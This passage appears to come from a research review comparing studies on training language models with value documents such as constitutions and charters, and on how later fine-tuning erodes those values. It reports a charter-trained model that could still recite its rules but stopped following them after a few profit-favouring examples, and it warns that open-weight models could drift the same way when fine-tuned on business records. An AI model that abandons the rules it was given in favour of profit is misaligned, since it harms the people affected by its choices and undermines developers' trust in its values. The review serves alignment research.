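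A better explanation is that elasticity describes how well a model predicts text, not how it acts. Fine-tuning changed which motive guided the charter-trained model's choices without destroying what it had learned from the documents, since it could still recite the rules after it had stopped following them. The fine-tuning examples also came last and resembled the test, and the theorem doesn't account for either advantage.

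Small amounts of value training may still be vulnerable to later data, as the elasticity theory predicts. The loss of compassion for animals fits this, although Tice and colleagues' models did not drift back towards their pretrained behaviour during harmless fine-tuning. The theory is least useful for estimating how much early training would protect a value, because the number of tokens is a poor predictor of whether later examples will change the model's behaviour.

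### Differences that may explain the results

The studies differ in several ways at once, and no experiment has varied them one at a time.

| Study | Main content of the documents | Aim of later training | What remained of the documents' effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | A constitution and stories about good AI | Avoiding harm | A clear advantage |
| Li and colleagues | Principles and the reasons for them | Following the principles | A large drop in harmful actions |
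| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | Reports linking concern for animals to good results | Unrelated tasks | Some compassion, but no lead over questions and answers |
| OpenAI | AI systems making good or bad choices | Mathematics, code and general reasoning | Mainly differences on familiar questions |
| Baines and colleagues | A charter for assigning crews | Assigning crews, with a few examples favouring profit | Knowledge of the charter, but little rule-following |

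The aim of the later training seems to best explain how much of the earlier value training survived. Documents helped most when later examples or rewards supported the same values, less when these didn't address them, and least when even a few contradicted them. The email-agent experiment supports this explanation because it changed only the proportion of conflicting answers and kept the documents the same.

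Later training may also need to connect the documents to the model's own behavior. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their models on conversations that applied the principles, whereas OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* found that much of the benefit of early training depended on post-training with matching answers. OpenAI's result may therefore not show what documents could do as part of a complete training process.

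The content of the documents probably matters too. OpenAI used stories and articles about particular choices, while the Anthropic studies focused more on explaining principles. But explanations alone may not be enough. When Baines and colleagues removed worked examples from the charter documents, a Gemma model followed the charter 37 percent of the time, down from 65 percent with the examples. Without any charter documents, it did so 22 percent of the time.

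Another difference is how the model was trained before the documents were added. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their results differ from those of Tice and colleagues because they started with a model already trained to follow instructions, while Tice and colleagues started with base models. The Google DeepMind team also suspects that starting with a pretrained model helped, mainly because midtraining a finished assistant damaged its existing skills.

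These explanations offer little reassurance to a developer who publishes a model's weights. A company could unintentionally change the model's values by fine-tuning it on its own business records, if a few hundred of them favour profit over a rule. Like the flies that looked normal until Hsp90 ran short, the model might seem unchanged in conversation until it had to choose between profit and the rule.
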